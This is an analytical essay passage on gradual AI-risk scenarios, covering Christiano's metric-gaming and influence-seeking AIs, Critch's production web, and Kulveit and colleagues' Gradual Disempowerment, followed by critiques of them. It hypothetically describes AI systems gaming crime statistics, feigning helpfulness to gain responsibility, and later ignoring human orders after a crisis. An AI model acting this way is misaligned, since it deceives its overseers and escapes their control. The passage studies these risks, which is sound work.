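Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her. A campaign can try a thousand messages on people like Bob and keep whichever works best. This method doesn't work for helping him decide well, because nobody can quickly measure whether he has. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals that people can measure easily and soon.

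The same problem arises with crime. A city that wants to be safer might reward an AI for reducing the number of reported crimes. At first the AI sends patrols where burglaries are common, and the streets become safer. Later, when the easy improvements have run out, it may find that making crimes harder to report lowers the number further. The city notices, bans that method and chooses a better measure, and the AI finds a way to satisfy that one too.

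Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while. But as the world becomes more complicated, they will need AI to find the faults in their measures, and they will have to use measures to judge that AI too. Companies will report profits and governments will report satisfied citizens, but both figures will reflect less and less of how people's lives are going. Many people will sense that something has gone wrong without being able to say what. A state that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

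None of the AIs in this story needs to have control as a goal, and there may be no moment when anyone takes control. There is still some steering, since an AI that keeps finding new ways to lower reported crime is a consequentialist in the behavioural sense. But nobody steers the overall result, which comes from millions of such systems and the people who use them.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out their steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. The group still reaches the restaurant even though different people lead at different times.

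His main example is a story about companies, which he calls the production web:

1. Software firms start selling AI assistants that study a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend better decisions. Managers soon let the software manage their staff directly.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it, and some companies replace even their chief executives.
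3. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Between them they supply materials, buildings, power and robots, and can keep going without any outside company.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their human workers on generous terms.
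5. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. They also stop using ordinary banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing.
6. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans die out.

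Critch then varies the story. In a second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. The ending is the same each time, because faster producers keep outcompeting slower ones. So if someone persuades one company to keep its human managers, a rival will probably take its place.

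This whole process is an optimizing system by the behavioural definition used for the builders in the closed chamber, since it returns to its course after a disturbance. A defender of the original claim could therefore say that the process is the coherent consequentialist, but the claim would then be about an economy rather than an AI. This would also weaken premise four, because competition involves no forecasting and can't prepare for a new law before parliament passes it, although the companies can and may lobby against it. Critch prefers not to call such processes agents because he thinks this would confuse more than it explained.

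#### Would AIs that serve their owners let this happen?

A critic who discussed the story with Critch thought it rested on an unstated assumption that the AIs were misaligned. The critic asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders would stop giving them what they want. An aligned AI chief executive could produce as efficiently as any other and then spend the proceeds on people. It could also tell its board that things were going badly and help to arrange a treaty.

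Critch answered that the board might have given up those conversations. In his scenario, the AI at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings make the company slower than its competitors, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wants the others to slow down, but the boards never reach an agreement. On this account, each AI does roughly what its owners ask, and the failure is in the bargaining between owners.

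Much then depends on how large an advantage a company gets from neglecting people. Suppose there are a hundred companies of equal size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other 99 spend some of their income on people and grow by 5 per cent. The first company will be as large as all the others combined after about 99 years. If looking after people slows the others' growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 9.9 per cent, catching up with their combined size takes about 5,000 years.

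The critic thought that the disadvantage from preserving human values was this small. Critch agreed that it would be small in the long run but expected it to matter early on, when companies were racing to automate and a company could lose a market by being a few months late. Neither had measured it. Rapid growth would make the problem more urgent. In the example, if the ruthless company grew by 100 per cent a year and the others by 50 per cent, it would catch up with all of them in 16 years.

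### Institutions that no longer need people

Economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think it matters at least as much that these systems don't work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

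About 60 per cent of US output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. This link between wages and what companies produce survived the industrial revolution because machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. AI might do those other tasks as well.

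This can reduce people's influence without making them poorer. Suppose ordinary households receive 60 per cent of an economy's income. The economy then grows tenfold, but their share falls to 10 per cent, most of it from benefits and investments. They are two-thirds richer, but their spending guides a tenth of the economy, down from more than half. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because companies run by AI can pay more for them.

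Governments depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing armies. They cite "rentier states", which live mainly on revenue from sources such as oil and tend to pay less attention to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police might also pay its citizens less attention.

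Culture has also needed people to pass it on, so a custom that destroyed the communities practising it usually died with them. This limited how harmful customs could become. If AIs write most of what people read and also write for one another, an ideology could spread even if it ruined every human who adopted it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a well-functioning state protects people from harmful economic change, it can move the problem elsewhere. If governments support people who have lost their jobs to AI, these people depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. A country that slows its growth to protect human jobs may lose power to countries that don't.

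In this account, every AI can do exactly what its instructions say. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change that no AI directs, but they assume that the long process from invention to everyday use will keep giving people chances to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic and think that each step may leave people with less power to intervene. A company that takes ten years to replace its accountants ends up depending on the software as much as one that does it in ten months.

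#### How much do people's rights depend on their usefulness?

The comparison with oil states supports this argument only up to a point. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. These examples suggest that rights can outlast the economic need for the people who hold them, at least for a time. However, Norway still needs its workers, pensioners live in states that depend on younger people, and no country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone.

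In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat technology as developing by its own logic while society slides towards disaster without resisting. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that could slow it down, such as people forming movements or governments changing course. The fear of a technology can also affect events as much as the technology does. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

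The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they say much more about how resistance could fail than about how it could succeed, and Jedlička is right that history contains many sudden reversals. Epoch AI's forecast somewhat supports his point, because waves of visible job losses would give people a strong reason to organise long before AI had transformed everything.

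Resistance could make things better or worse. Jedlička expects that the approach of very advanced AI may set off a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. That possibility makes the future harder to predict, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will steer it.

### Agents within the process

A defender of the claim can accept most of this and point out that agents carry out these diffuse processes. The industrial revolution had no overall goal, but Watt and thousands of people like him each worked persistently towards their own. If AIs take over the work of engineers and managers, they will need the same persistence, as premise two implies. An AI that runs a steel company will seek convergent means, such as money and political influence, on the company's behalf.

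This reply preserves an important point, since the production web could hardly work if its companies gave up whenever a supplier failed. It also explains why such a process might be hard to reverse. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have created a collective system much more powerful than themselves. Most of the actors in the world would then not want the change undone.

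AIs could each be consequentialist about separate, limited things without any of them pursuing the wider economic and social change. A steel company's AI need not have any goal about who governs the country, except when the government affects steel. Aligning each AI with its owner would still be worth doing, but it might not be enough, just as a fishery can collapse even if every fisherman has honest and competent employees.

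#### Competition as a filter

Competition might also change which kinds of AI exist. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that some AIs may come to seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. If people then give more responsibility to AIs that seem helpful and straightforward, it will try to seem that way. He adds that influence-seeking could arise in a single computer or across a whole economy, wherever people keep what works and discard the rest.

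Kulveit and colleagues cite a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects evolutionary pressure to favour selfish AIs. However, dog breeding may be a closer comparison than natural selection for systems that people choose to copy. Breeders kept the animals they liked, and most dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are. But breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for a flat face and paid less attention to the side effects. As long as people decide which AIs to keep, selection should favour whatever people notice and reward. It will favour AIs that seek influence if people can't tell them from harmless ones, or if AIs start deciding instead.

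Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He thinks it very plausible that they would appear by default, though developers improve their models in small steps and might establish good behaviour before a model is clever enough to fake it.

#### A later agent

A long transition without a dominant agent could still end with one. Christiano imagines influence-seeking AIs that do useful work for years because that is their best way to gain more responsibility. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once, and people can no longer recover without them. At that point the AIs have nothing more to gain from behaving well. People could also lose control quietly, if a general gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

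An agent that arrived after broad automation would have an easier task than one taking over today's economy. It wouldn't have to build robot factories or get people to run the power stations, because companies would already have built the factories and automated the power stations for commercial reasons. This is the second narrowed version of the claim, and the diffuse accounts give no reason to reject it, since they mostly describe the world in which such an AI would start.

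Economic and social changes affect how likely a consequentialist AI is to succeed. If AI spreads slowly and people use the time well, the agent might face working safeguards and many other AIs with an interest in stopping it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. For example, a bank can refuse its payments, and a data centre can cut off its electricity. But if other AIs run the bank and the data centre by then, these limits will be reliable only if those AIs enforce them reliably.
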